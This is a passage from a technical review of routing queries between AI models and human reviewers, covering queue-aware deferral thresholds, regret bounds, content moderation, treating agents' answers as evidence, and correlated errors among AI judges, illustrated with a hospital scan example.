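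In the main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and waiting costs 0.03 per round. If reviewers always finish before the next query arrives, no query waits, so the marginal cost is 0.25 and the accuracy threshold is 0.75. If a review instead finishes with probability 0.35 per round, a query sent to an empty queue has a 65% chance of still being there at the next round, and it then waits 1/0.35 = 2.86 rounds on average. This adds 0.65 × 2.86 × 0.03 = 0.056 to the marginal cost and lowers the threshold to 0.694. At this review speed, the threshold is never higher than 0.694, whatever the queue length or the number of rounds left.

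The next table lists the thresholds for the last round and shows how they apply to the hospital's rare scans. The AI is right on 60% of these scans, so accepting its answer has an expected loss from errors of 0.40.

| Scans already waiting | Marginal cost of a referral | Accuracy threshold | What happens to a rare scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.306 | 0.694 | Goes to the radiologist |
| 1 | 0.391 | 0.609 | Goes to the radiologist |
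| 2 | 0.477 | 0.523 | AI's answer stands |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.437 | AI's answer stands |

Earlier in the run, a referral can also delay scans that haven't arrived yet, which strengthens the case for referring fewer scans. Suppose one scan arrives per round, 30% of scans are rare, and the radiologist is always right, as Saketos and colleagues assume of their reviewers. With the same three costs, the long-run results for different ways of handling rare scans are as follows. The cost includes reviews, waiting and errors, except the AI's errors on routine scans, which are the same in every row.

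| Rule for rare scans | Share of all scans referred | Average number waiting | Cost per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 0% | 0 | 120 |
| Always refer | 30% | 3.9 | 192 |
| Refer a fixed share at random (best share) | 14% | 0.42 | 112 |
| Refer if at most one scan is waiting | 24% | 0.75 | 106 |
| Refer only if no scan is waiting | 19% | 0.36 | 102 |

Always referring rare scans is worse than never referring them, even though the radiologist has time for 35 scans per hundred rounds and only 30 rare ones arrive. Rare scans sometimes arrive close together, and a radiologist who is busy 86% of the time takes a long while to catch up. Compared with never referring, referring the best fixed share of rare scans saves 8 per thousand scans, and referring them only when no scan is waiting saves 18. The second policy refers more scans than the first, but fewer of them wait because it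 refers them when the radiologist is free.

### Learning from reviews that arrive late

The router can learn the accuracies h_j only from completed reviews. If a query joins a queue of six, its result arrives after the other six, and the router makes many decisions in the meantime. Referring queries to learn about the AI also lengthens the queue, which delays later results and makes further referrals harder to justify.

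Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, repeats four steps in each round:

1. It adds the results of any reviews that have just finished.
2. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the AI's accuracy at each level.
3. It treats these bounds as the true accuracies and recalculates the marginal cost of a referral.
4. It defers the new query if the lower bound for its level is below the accuracy threshold.

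For a level with n completed reviews and an observed accuracy of ĥ, the lower bound is the smallest q that satisfies

n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how poorly an accuracy of q explains an observed accuracy of p. For 100,000 queries, the right-hand side is 13.96. If every reviewed answer was right, the bound is 0.03 after four reviews, 0.25 after ten and 0.70 after 39. The four lucky answers that ended reviews of rare scans in an earlier example would have almost no effect here. With the costs above, the router needs at most 39 reviews before it accepts answers from a level with a perfect record. It needs fewer when the queue is long, because the threshold is then lower.

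This caution may also lead the router to accept an answer that it should have deferred. If it underestimates the AI's accuracy at every level, it expects too many later queries to need review, so it may overestimate the value of keeping the queue short. Saketos and colleagues prove that these errors add little to the regret. The delay in feedback also does limited harm because the queue has a maximum length. In the main experiments, at most eight referred queries can be awaiting a result at any time.

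Regret here is the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the AI's accuracy at every level and faces the same queue. If every level's accuracy is either equal to each threshold that applies to it or at least γ away, regret grows at most as K log T / γ. Without that condition it grows at most as √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

No algorithm can do much better in general. Let τ̄ be the long-run threshold when the queue is empty. For any algorithm that does reasonably well on every version of the problem, the regret from learning about a level with accuracy h_j above τ̄ eventually grows at least as fast as

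c_e × (h_j − τ̄) / kl(h_j, τ̄) × log T.

Levels with accuracy below τ̄ don't add to this bound, because referring their queries to an empty queue is the right choice and provides results without adding regret. With immediate service, τ̄ is 0.75 and KL-PBD's regret approaches this lower bound in long runs. For 100,000 queries, the formula gives about 16 for a level with accuracy 0.95 and 82 for one with accuracy 0.80, because 0.80 is much harder to distinguish from 0.75.

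The worst-case upper and lower bounds also grow at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. But with the experiments' costs, 21 equally common levels and 100,000 queries, the upper bound is about 23,000 and the lower bound is less than 0.1. Neither bound helps much in predicting what a hospital would lose. In the experiments, KL-PBD's average regret was between 100 and 452.

### Tests on exam questions

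Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedMCQA). Small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times. Each run drew 100,000 queries from one question set, and simulated reviewers supplied the known answer after a random wait. The table shows average regret over 100 runs. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious version of the algorithm, and the last two columns show results for simpler rules. One uses the share of answers that agree as the chance of being right. The other learns the accuracies but ignores the queue unless it is full.

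| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Trusts self-agreement | Ignores the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 256 | 71 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 232 | 4,985 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,579 | 5,248 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 146 | 2,228 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 529 | 21,540 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 1,501 | 21,832 |

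On the medical questions, trusting self-agreement produced 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. This rule treated answers as certain when all 20 agreed, but in those cases the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The larger model's regret of 2,579 amounts to about 2.6 extra wrong answers per hundred queries.

On the mathematics questions, self-agreement was a better guide to accuracy, and the trusting rule beat the standard KL-PBD in two of the four tests. The trusting rule's regret grows in proportion to the number of queries, so KL-PBD should eventually overtake it, but it had not done so after 200,000 queries with the larger model on NuminaMath. The less cautious KL-PBD+ beat the trusting rule in all six tests but lost narrowly in one of three further tests with another small model. KL-PBD's theoretical guarantees don't cover KL-PBD+.

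Saketos and colleagues also varied the reviewers' speed, using the larger model, the medical questions and 50,000 queries. The last two rows of the next table show a rule that responds to the queue and one that uses a fixed confidence threshold. Both rely on self-agreement.

| Chance that a review finishes per round | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD+ | 36 | 39 | 31 | 30 | 42 |
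| Same learning, ignores the queue | 8,605 | 3,074 | 585 | 285 | 42 |
| Trusts self-agreement, responds to the queue | 532 | 1,291 | 1,767 | 2,269 | 2,511 |
| Trusts self-agreement, fixed threshold | 1,285 | 2,657 | 3,605 | 3,793 | 2,511 |

When reviews are immediate, responding to the queue makes no difference. At the slowest speed, ignoring the queue multiplies regret by more than 200. That comparison is a little unfair, since few organisations would keep a rule that leaves the review queue full about half the time. The last two rows are closer to a choice a hospital might face, and there the fixed threshold had roughly double the regret at most speeds below 1. But Saketos and colleagues set that threshold as if all 21 confidence levels were equally common, which put it at a disadvantage. They did not test a fixed threshold, or a fixed shadow price, based on learned accuracies and the actual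 mix of queries. In the hospital example above, the best fixed share cost about 10% more than the best queue rule.

Someone also has to set the holding cost, the model's penalty for waiting, and this can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In a simulation with an error cost of 2, Saketos and colleagues raised the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5 per round. The average queue fell from 2.8 queries to 0.2, the share of queries sent to reviewers fell from 50% to 23%, and overall accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. A hospital can measure how long its scans wait, but the harm from a day's delay differs between a suspected stroke and a routine screening scan, and the model uses one holding cost for both.

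### What changes if reviewers make mistakes

The assumption that reviewers are always right matters as much as the cost of waiting. The hospital's radiologist is right on 85% of rare scans, so a referral prevents only 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 errors on average, rather than the 0.40 that a perfect radiologist would prevent. The marginal cost of a referral is at least 0.306 even when the queue is empty, so at these costs the hospital should never refer a rare scan. A router that assumed a perfect radiologist would refer many of them.

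The decision rule is easy to correct if the radiologist's accuracy is known. The router should compare the marginal cost with c_e times the contextual reward gap (here, the radiologist's accuracy minus the AI's) rather than with the AI's expected error cost. Learning is harder to correct because the hospital would need biopsies or second readings for some scans to find out how often the radiologist is wrong.

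Some cases may also take longer to review than others. Saketos and colleagues assume every query takes the same time on average, but they suggest low-confidence queries may be harder to review. If rare scans take twice as long to read, each one delays the scans waiting behind it by twice as much, so the router should refer fewer of them.

### Posts that do harm while they wait

Lykouris and Weng, whose work Saketos and colleagues cite as closely related, model content moderation. When a post arrives, the AI keeps it up or takes it down, and the platform decides whether to also queue it for review. The platform also chooses which waiting post a reviewer sees next. If a harmful post stays up, or a harmless one stays down, the loss continues in every period until a reviewer corrects the decision or people stop looking at the post.

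The platform has three kinds of loss to balance:

- Classification loss comes from making the wrong default decision about a whole type of post, such as keeping up a type that is usually harmful.
- Idiosyncrasy loss comes from posts that are exceptions to their type. If 95% of some videos are harmful, removing them all is the right default, but it wrongly removes the other 5% unless someone reviews them.
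- Delay loss builds up while posts wait for a reviewer.

If the platform already has the right default for each type, a simple rule balances the other two losses. It sends a post of type k to review when

β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k,

where r_k is the expected loss per period from leaving the default decision in place, ℓ_k is the number of periods for which the post matters, and Q_k is the number of posts of that type already waiting. Suppose there is one type of post, r is 0.2 and ℓ is 400. The theory sets β to 1/√400 = 0.05, so the platform sends posts to review as long as no more than four are waiting. With a fixed rule, the average extra loss per period can grow in proportion to ℓ. With this rule, it grows only as √ℓ.

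When the losses are unknown, replacing r_k with an optimistic estimate, as a bandit algorithm would, can fail badly. Suppose half of all text posts are harmful and they stay relevant for a long time, while 95% of videos are harmful but soon forgotten. Text posts then fill the queue, and reviewers may never see a video. With no data about videos, the AI keeps them all up. A second queue fixes this. It has room for one post, is reserved for types that the AI can't yet classify with confidence, and is always reviewed first. In KL-PBD, a low estimate of the AI's accuracy is enough to produce more reviews, but a moderation platform also has to make sure that posts useful for learning get to the front of the queue.

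In experiments on datasets of online comments, deciding by queue length led to substantially fewer misclassifications than the usual fixed risk thresholds. In a separate simulation, where the number of reviewers fell from nine to two for a fifth of the time, the queue-based rule's average regret stayed close to zero, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse. However, the rule was given the average losses in advance in that simulation. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long each type of post will matter.

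### When every task goes to the AI first

Many customer-service systems let the AI try each request first and pass on only those it fails to resolve. The router influences the queue by deciding how much to spend on the AI. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a chatbot that resolves a request of type k with probability p_k × c, where c is the amount spent on the request, between 0 and 1. Unresolved requests join a separate queue for each type. One person works on one request at a time and finishes a type-k request with probability μ_k per round.

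Their algorithm learns p_k and μ_k from results. It uses optimistic estimates of both, written p̄_k and μ̄_k. When a request arrives and Q_k of its type are waiting, the rule is to spend the full amount on the chatbot if

r_k × p̄_k × Q_k ≥ V,

and nothing otherwise. Here r_k is the penalty for leaving such a request unfinished at the end of the run, and V is a constant that sets how much the platform values saving money over keeping queues short. The person works on the type with the highest r_k × Q_k × μ̄_k. With V set to √T, regret grows at most as K√(T log T) for K types, provided the system has some spare human capacity.

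In this model, the chatbot costs money and the person's time is free but limited, so the platform uses the chatbot only to reduce the person's workload. One unit of chatbot spending on type k saves p_k/μ_k rounds of human work on average. The best types to automate are therefore those that the chatbot handles well and the person handles slowly. The chatbot may not be worth using on requests that a person could settle in one round, even if it handles them well.

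The guarantee allows long waits. Montanari and colleagues prove that each queue grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but their objective penalizes only requests still unfinished at the end. Their simulated comparison of policies has 10,000 rounds, so V would be 100 under the theorem's setting. Once the estimates are accurate, the chatbot starts on the first type of request only when 54 are waiting. Customers might accept that wait for refund claims but not for a locked bank account. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by penalizing every round of waiting.

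In simulations with five request types and 100 runs, the algorithm outperformed three simpler policies. One always used the chatbot and another never did. Both chose the person's next task without checking which queues were long, so they were easy to beat. The third used the same decision rule as the algorithm, but with plain averages instead of optimistic estimates. The algorithm was not tested on real customer requests. The rule only ever turns the chatbot fully on or off because success is assumed to rise in a straight line with spending.

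### When no rule can keep up

A queue-based rule can time referrals well, but it can't create more human time. In Montanari and colleagues' model, a stable system is possible only if

Σ_k λ_k(1 − p_k)/μ_k ≤ 1,

where λ_k is the share of requests that are of type k. The left-hand side is the fraction of the time the person would be busy if the chatbot tried everything. In their simulated example it is 0.68. Without the chatbot it would be 2.5, so the person would have two and a half times as much work as one person can do.

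Drift can push a system past this limit. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies a threshold that changes with both congestion and the AI's reliability. One strategy is to lower the threshold when the AI becomes less reliable, accepting a longer queue to offset some of the added risk. The paper also identifies a limit on the combination of workload and drift, beyond which no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely.

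The hospital could cross such a limit overnight. Suppose it requires a human reading whenever the AI's accuracy is below 85%. At first this applies only to rare scans, which are 30% of the total, and the radiologist can read 35% of all scans. Then the new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy on routine scans to 80%, and every scan needs a human reading. The queue now grows by about 65 scans for every hundred that arrive, whatever order the radiologist reads them in. Until someone fixes the AI, the hospital has to find more radiologists, take fewer scans or accept a lower standard.

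## The case for treating an agent's answer as evidence

The rules so far treat an agent's answer as final, which can waste useful information. If the router picks the radiologist, her reading becomes the diagnosis, and the only remedy for a poor record is to pick someone else. Suppose 10% of scans show a tumour, and a cautious junior doctor flags 95% of those but also 30% of the healthy ones. The doctor is right on 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 72.5% of scans, so a router that scored agents by accuracy would do better to call every scan healthy, which is right on 90%. But the chance of a tumour falls from 10% to 0.8% when this doctor clears a scan, and rises to 26% when the doctor flags one. A hospital that knew these figures could safely use the doctor to clear most scans and send the flagged ones to someone else.

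### Estimating errors without the truth

To use answers as evidence, the router needs to know how each agent tends to err, which normally means checking answers against the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model gives each true answer c a frequency p_c and each agent an error matrix e_a[k, c], the probability that agent a answers k when the truth is c. It assumes that, for a given truth, the agents err independently. The probability that the truth is c, given everyone's answers, is then proportional to

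p_c × Π_a e_a[k_a, c].

The fitting method starts from a guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates two steps. It uses the current error matrices to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be the true one on each task, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the matrices and the frequencies.

Suppose the AI, the radiologist and another junior doctor read the same 1,000 routine scans. Their true accuracies are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. For simplicity, the two possible diagnoses are equally common and each reader is equally accurate on both.

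| Result | Expected number of scans | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 685 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AI disagrees with the others | 55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Radiologist disagrees with the others | 85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Junior doctor disagrees with the others | 175 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Taking the majority as the truth gives estimated accuracies of 0.945, 0.915 and 0.825. The first round of fitting changes them to 0.944, 0.906 and 0.805, and further rounds bring them to the true values without any biopsies. This works because the three pairs of readers agree on 86%, 77% and 74% of scans, and only one set of accuracies better than chance fits all three figures. Two readers would not be enough, because agreement on 86% of scans fits both accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 and the mistaken estimates of 0.86 and 1.00 described earlier.

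Combining all three answers gives the right diagnosis on 96.7% of these scans, compared with 95% for the AI alone, which is a small gain for two human readings per scan. A hospital would probably do better to have all three read a sample of scans and use the estimated error rates to route the rest.

### Correcting an answer after buying it

With numerical forecasts, the router can correct a predictable error directly. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil and colleagues study a router that learns such corrections while deciding which answers to buy. If h is the router's own forecast and M is the agent's answer, the final forecast is

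M + f(M − h).

The router chooses the function f before it receives the answer. In the experiments, f is a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant bias and scale down an agent's larger disagreements.

Suppose the router's own forecast has an expected squared error of 4. An agent's answers are 3 degrees too high on average, with random noise of variance 1, so their expected squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. Subtracting 3 degrees from each answer reduces this to 1. If the agent charges a fee equivalent to 1 unit of squared error, the error plus the fee is 11 without the correction and 2 with it, compared with 4 for the router's own forecast. The agent is therefore worth asking only if the router corrects its answer.

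The router can also blend the agent's corrected answer with its own forecast, h. If their errors are independent and h has no bias, moving the corrected answer a fifth of the way towards h lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.8.

At first, though, the router doesn't know the correction. Suppose it subtracts the agent's average past error. The first answer it buys has an expected squared error of 10, and after n purchases the next answer has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n. The average of squared error plus the fee is then expected to be 11 after one purchase, 7 after two and 4.2 after five, and it first falls below 4 after the sixth. A router that judged the agent by this average would probably stop buying too soon, and the correction would then stop improving. Ordinary confidence bounds don't prevent this, because they allow for random noise but not for an unfinished correction,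 which always makes the agent look worse than it could be.

Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, allows for this because the total loss from learning a correction is limited. In the example, the excess error is 9 on the first purchase and 1/n after that, which adds up to about 16.5 over a thousand purchases. More generally, the total grows only logarithmically. The algorithm gives less weight to losses that it recorded while very uncertain about an agent. It then scores each agent by

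(router's own expected error) − (agent's expected error after correction) − fee + margin,

where the margin is larger for agents the router knows less about. It buys from the agent with the highest score, or uses its own forecast if no score is positive. In the version with a theoretical guarantee, the margin is twice what it would be if the corrections were already perfect.

With high probability, regret grows no faster than √T log T. It is measured against a benchmark that knows the true probabilities but, like the router, must choose its agent and correction before seeing the answer. The proof assumes the best corrections and the expected errors are linear in known features. If they are only approximately linear, the bound gains a term that grows roughly in proportion to T. The router must also observe the outcome of every task, which is realistic for weather but often not for medicine.

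The tests used the synthetic task and three weather tasks described earlier. The table gives average cost, including fees.

| | Synthetic | Melbourne | Jena | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own forecast only | 0.109 | 5.40 | 4.18 | 2.72 |
| Best router that leaves answers unchanged | 0.083 | 4.61 | 4.02 | 2.64 |
| Corrects answers, weights all losses equally | 0.081 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 2.63 |
| Response-Aware UCB | 0.081 | 4.49 | 3.73 | 2.59 |

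Response-Aware UCB had a 2–7% lower cost than the best router without corrections. Almost all of that reduction came from correcting answers, since the special weighting made a difference only in Delhi. In Jena, correction mattered more than the choice of agent. Asking the available agents in rotation and correcting their answers gave a cost of 3.97 there, lower than the best router that left answers unchanged. On the other three tasks, asking in rotation was worse than never asking.

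The advantage also depends on the fee. As the fee in Jena rose from 0.17 to 8.52, the share of rounds on which the router bought answers fell from 96% to 0.1%, and its lead over the best alternative shrank from 0.31 to 0.008. The agents in Jena and Delhi were trained models with real errors, but those in Melbourne were simulated sensors with biases the experimenters added. None of the agents were people, and a doctor's bias may be less stable than a frozen model's, in which case the router would also need the methods for drift described earlier.

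### Deciding whether to ask again

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more general case for treating answers as evidence. They argue that language models don't need to follow Bayes' rule themselves, but the system that decides which models and tools to call should make decisions consistent with it. The system keeps a probability for each possible outcome y, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. When agent a sends a message z, the update is

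new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × p_a(z | y)^α_a.

Here p_a(z | y) is the probability of that message if the outcome is y. The exponent α_a reduces the weight of agents that are unreliable or that repeat what others have already said.

If a rare scan has two equally likely diagnoses and the AI reports a tumour, the probability of a tumour rises to 0.60. If the radiologist agrees, it rises to 0.89 when the radiologist's answer has full weight (an exponent of 1), or to 0.78 when the exponent is 0.5. If the radiologist disagrees, the radiologist's diagnosis has a probability of 0.79 at full weight.

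The system should ask another agent only if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost. Suppose a second radiologist is as accurate as the first and errs independently. When the AI and the first radiologist disagree, following the second raises the chance of a right diagnosis from 0.79 to 0.85. The second reading is therefore worth getting if a right diagnosis is worth more than about 17 readings. When the AI and the first radiologist agree, no single extra reading could change the diagnosis, so it appears to be worth nothing.

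Papamarkou and colleagues suggest such one-step calculations because working through every possible sequence of questions takes too long. But they can miss useful plans. For example, when the AI and the first radiologist agree, the hospital could ask a second radiologist, and a third if the second disagrees. This would raise accuracy on those scans from 0.89 to 0.95 and require an average of 1.2 extra readings.

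The system also carries its beliefs about each agent's competence from one task to the next, much as Wu and colleagues' router does. The position paper adds beliefs about the current task, which the system uses to decide whether it has enough answers.

Papamarkou and colleagues consider several objections to using explicit probabilities. They accept that prompts and fixed workflows already coordinate language models well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities holds them back. Bandit methods and reinforcement learning can also handle uncertainty without keeping a probability for each outcome. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that explicit probabilities become more useful when a system has to decide whether more information is worth getting, or when to call a person.

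Estimating p_a(z | y) is likely to be the hardest part when the message is a page of free text. If the estimates are poor, the system could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still assign high probability to a wrong answer. The paper proposes learning p_a(z | y) from logs of past messages and outcomes, and recalibrating it as new results arrive. The paper offers design patterns rather than experiments, so it doesn't show that such a system would beat a simpler one.

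### Weighing several agents at once

On any kind of case, a router that follows one agent at a time can't do better than the best agent for that kind. The method in *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) instead weighs every agent's advice. In the paper's setting, each agent estimates how well every available treatment would work. The system sees only the result of the treatment it chooses, but it can use that result to judge every agent's estimate.

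An expertise tree begins with one rule for weighing advice on all cases. It divides the cases, for instance into heart patients and others, if separate rules would have earned more on past cases. Each new rule then has fewer cases to learn from. If a split puts shares p and 1 − p of the cases in the two groups, and regret grows like √T, the expected gain is

gT − (√p + √(1−p) − 1) R(T),

where g is the gain per case from using the best rule for each group and R(T) is the regret of a single learner. For an even split, the term in brackets is 0.41. If R(T) were exactly √T, the split would need a gain of more than 0.041 per case to pay off over 100 cases, but only 0.0041 over 10,000.

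In simulations with 4 or 32 agents, expertise trees performed better than nearest-neighbour and single-agent methods as the number of regions with different expertise rose to 64. With only one region, they did almost as well as a method that never splits. But the simulated agents gave honest advice in some regions and deliberately bad advice in others, so splitting helped much more than it would with real doctors.

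Asking every agent about every task is expensive. *KABB* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2025) uses a bandit method to pick a few language-model agents for each query, and another model merges their answers. The 24 agents are built from six models with different prompts. The method scores a group of agents by its past success, with older results counting less, and by how well the agents' skills match the query and complement each other.

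The main test used 805 instructions and models that are all now obsolete. A GPT-4-based judge compared each answer to one from an older GPT-4 model. KABB won 77.9% of the comparisons, and Mixture of Agents, which asks all six models every time, won 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that KABB matched Mixture of Agents at a seventh of the cost. However, DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, won 80.1% on its own. Without the two DeepSeek models, KABB won 62.4% and the best remaining model won 51.3%. Combining answers therefore helped when the models were closer in quality, but not when one was much stronger than most of the others.

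### When agents make the same mistakes

Extra answers are much less useful if agents tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose the AI and the radiologist are as accurate as before on routine scans but struggle with the same blurry images, so they are both wrong on the same 3% of scans instead of 0.5%. Dawid and Skene's model wrongly treats their extra agreement as evidence of skill. It estimates the AI's accuracy at 0.98 and the radiologist's at 0.93, and lowers the junior doctor's to 0.78. The AI's estimated error rate is less than half its true rate.

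The correlation between the two readers' errors in this example is 0.38. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 among nine language models from seven developers, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With k agents and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

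For the nine models this is 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The next table shows percentage accuracy on four tests.

| Test | Best single model | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene model | Predicted vote if errors were independent |
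|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

The best single model is easier to identify afterwards than in advance. On the first three tests, Kohli also treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so adding a person to a panel of models may help more than adding another model.

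Using models from different developers does not reliably prevent shared errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study each came from two different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained their shared errors. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data and found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Changing only the prompt seems to add little. When Zhang and colleagues built all of KABB's agents from one Llama model, the system won 34.7% of comparisons, compared with 34.4% for the model alone.

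The pattern of agreement among judges can itself be informative, so Kohli's conclusion that better ways of combining votes can't solve the problem is too strong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an extreme example. When the true label is "yes", nearly all the judges lean the same way, but which way is random. When it is "no", they split about evenly. Each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, so a method that assumes independence can't extract any information from their votes, however many judges there are. A method that measures how strongly they agree can identify the label almost perfectly. On three real datasets, the paper's model of dependence between judges also outperformed the standard methods.

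Shared errors also make second readings less valuable. If the two radiologists' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the second reading adds about 0.036 right diagnoses per disputed scan instead of 0.059. A gain that small may still justify buying an extra answer from a cheap language model. It is harder to justify a radiologist's time, because a first human reading of a rare scan adds 0.25. The hospital whose radiologist can read only 20% of scans should therefore not use the radiologist's time for second readings while some rare scans have no human reading.

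## Do agents differ enough for routing to pay?

Every approach so far requires that the agents be better at different tasks, or at least that the better agent's lead be larger on some tasks than on others. If the hospital's AI and radiologist were equally accurate on every kind of scan, routing would not improve accuracy, even if the router measured both perfectly.

### The disagreement formula

Wu and colleagues calculate how much routing gains over random assignment with the same shares of work. Let α be agent 1's share. Agent 1 has the higher expertise on a fraction p₁ of tasks, with an average lead of g₁, and agent 2 has it on a fraction p₂, with an average lead of g₂. If the shares allow every task to go to the better agent, which requires p₁ ≤ α ≤ 1 − p₂, then

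gain = (1 − α) p₁ g₁ + α p₂ g₂.

Random assignment already gives agent 1 a fraction α of the tasks it is better at, so routing can improve only the remaining 1 − α. The same reasoning gives the second term.

In the running example, let the AI be agent 1 and suppose the radiologist takes 30% of cases. The gain is

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.0105 + 0.0525 = 0.063.

Random assignment would score 0.857, and routing scores 0.92. Rare cases supply 0.0525 of the 0.063 gain, or five sixths. Both kinds of case have the same weight here, 0.21, so each contributes in proportion to its gap.

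For other shares, Wu and colleagues' more general result can be rearranged as

gain = α(1 − α) × (average gap on agent 1's tasks − average gap on agent 2's tasks),

where the gap is always agent 1's expertise minus agent 2's. With the radiologist at 20%, this gives 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.0125 + 0.25) = 0.042, the figure found earlier. For fixed shares, the gain depends on how much the gap varies between tasks, and it doesn't matter which agent is ahead overall. If the radiologist became 0.10 more accurate on every case, the hospital would make fewer errors, but routing would still add 0.063 over random assignment at a 30% share.

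Wu and colleagues use "disagreement regions" to mean the tasks on which one agent is better than the other, not the tasks on which their answers differ. Suppose two doctors are each right on 90% of every kind of scan, make errors independently, and choose between two diagnoses. They give different answers on 18% of scans, but routing between them doesn't improve accuracy, because the router can't tell in advance which of them will be right.

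The gap also depends on the information available to the router. The earlier router identifies only half of the rare cases. Among the cases it doesn't flag, the radiologist is more accurate than the AI by 0.003, because those cases include the rare ones it missed. The radiologist is therefore more accurate on average in both the flagged and unflagged groups, and at a 30% share the gain over random assignment falls from 0.063 to 0.026.

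### Alike, dominant or varying

Bhatt and colleagues propose a ratio for judging whether a set of agents is worth routing between:

appropriateness = C_max / C_rand.

C_max is the accuracy if every kind of task goes to the best agent for it, and C_rand is the accuracy if each task goes to an agent picked uniformly at random. For the hospital, C_max/C_rand is 0.92/0.865 = 1.064. Bhatt and colleagues use this ratio to compare three profiles of expertise: the agents are about equally good at everything, one agent is better at everything, or different agents are best at different things. The table shows what each profile implies for a router.

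| Profile | No costs or limits | Agents differ in cost | Best agent has limited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alike | Any agent will do | Use the cheapest | Share the work in any way |
| One dominant | Always use the dominant agent | Use it where its lead is worth the extra cost | Give it the tasks where its lead is largest |
| Strengths vary | Send each task to the best agent for it | Use a dearer agent only where its lead is worth the extra cost | Add a shadow price to each agent's time |

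The appropriateness ratio doesn't separate these profiles well, because it compares routing with random choice. An agent that is right on 95% of every kind of task, paired with one that is right on 55%, has a ratio of 0.95/0.75 = 1.27. That is far above the hospital's 1.064, even though always picking the first agent requires no router. Adding a third agent to the hospital that is right half the time on every kind of case would raise its ratio to 1.24 without improving any diagnosis. Dividing C_max by the accuracy of the best single agent is more useful for deciding whether to build a router, and gives 1.00 for the 95%/55% pair and 1.04 for the hospital. Random assignment is a fair comparison only when capacity limits fix the share of tasks each agent receives.

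Bhatt and colleagues also relate appropriateness to the agents' dissimilarity, which is the largest ratio between two agents' accuracies on any kind of task. They prove that in some routing problems appropriateness is at least as large as dissimilarity. This isn't true of every problem. In the hospital, dissimilarity is 0.85/0.60 = 1.42, but appropriateness is much lower because the large difference in accuracy affects only 30% of cases.

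An expensive dominant agent can destroy the value of routing, as Bhatt and colleagues warn, but a difference in cost can also create a reason to route. The senior radiologist in the earlier example is more accurate than the junior by 0.03 on routine cases and 0.12 on rare ones. Suppose each of the senior's readings costs more than the junior's, and that the extra cost equals the value of 0.05 correct diagnoses. After subtracting that cost, sending the senior only the rare cases scores 0.919, compared with 0.905 for always using the senior and 0.898 for always using the junior. If the extra cost were below 0.03, the senior should read every case, and if it were above 0.12, the junior should.

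A moderate fee can also make routing more valuable when strengths vary. With no fee, perfect routing beats the hospital's best single agent by 0.035. At a fee of 0.04 per radiologist reading, the AI and the radiologist are equally good value on their own, and routing beats either by 0.063. As the fee rises further, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears at 0.25.

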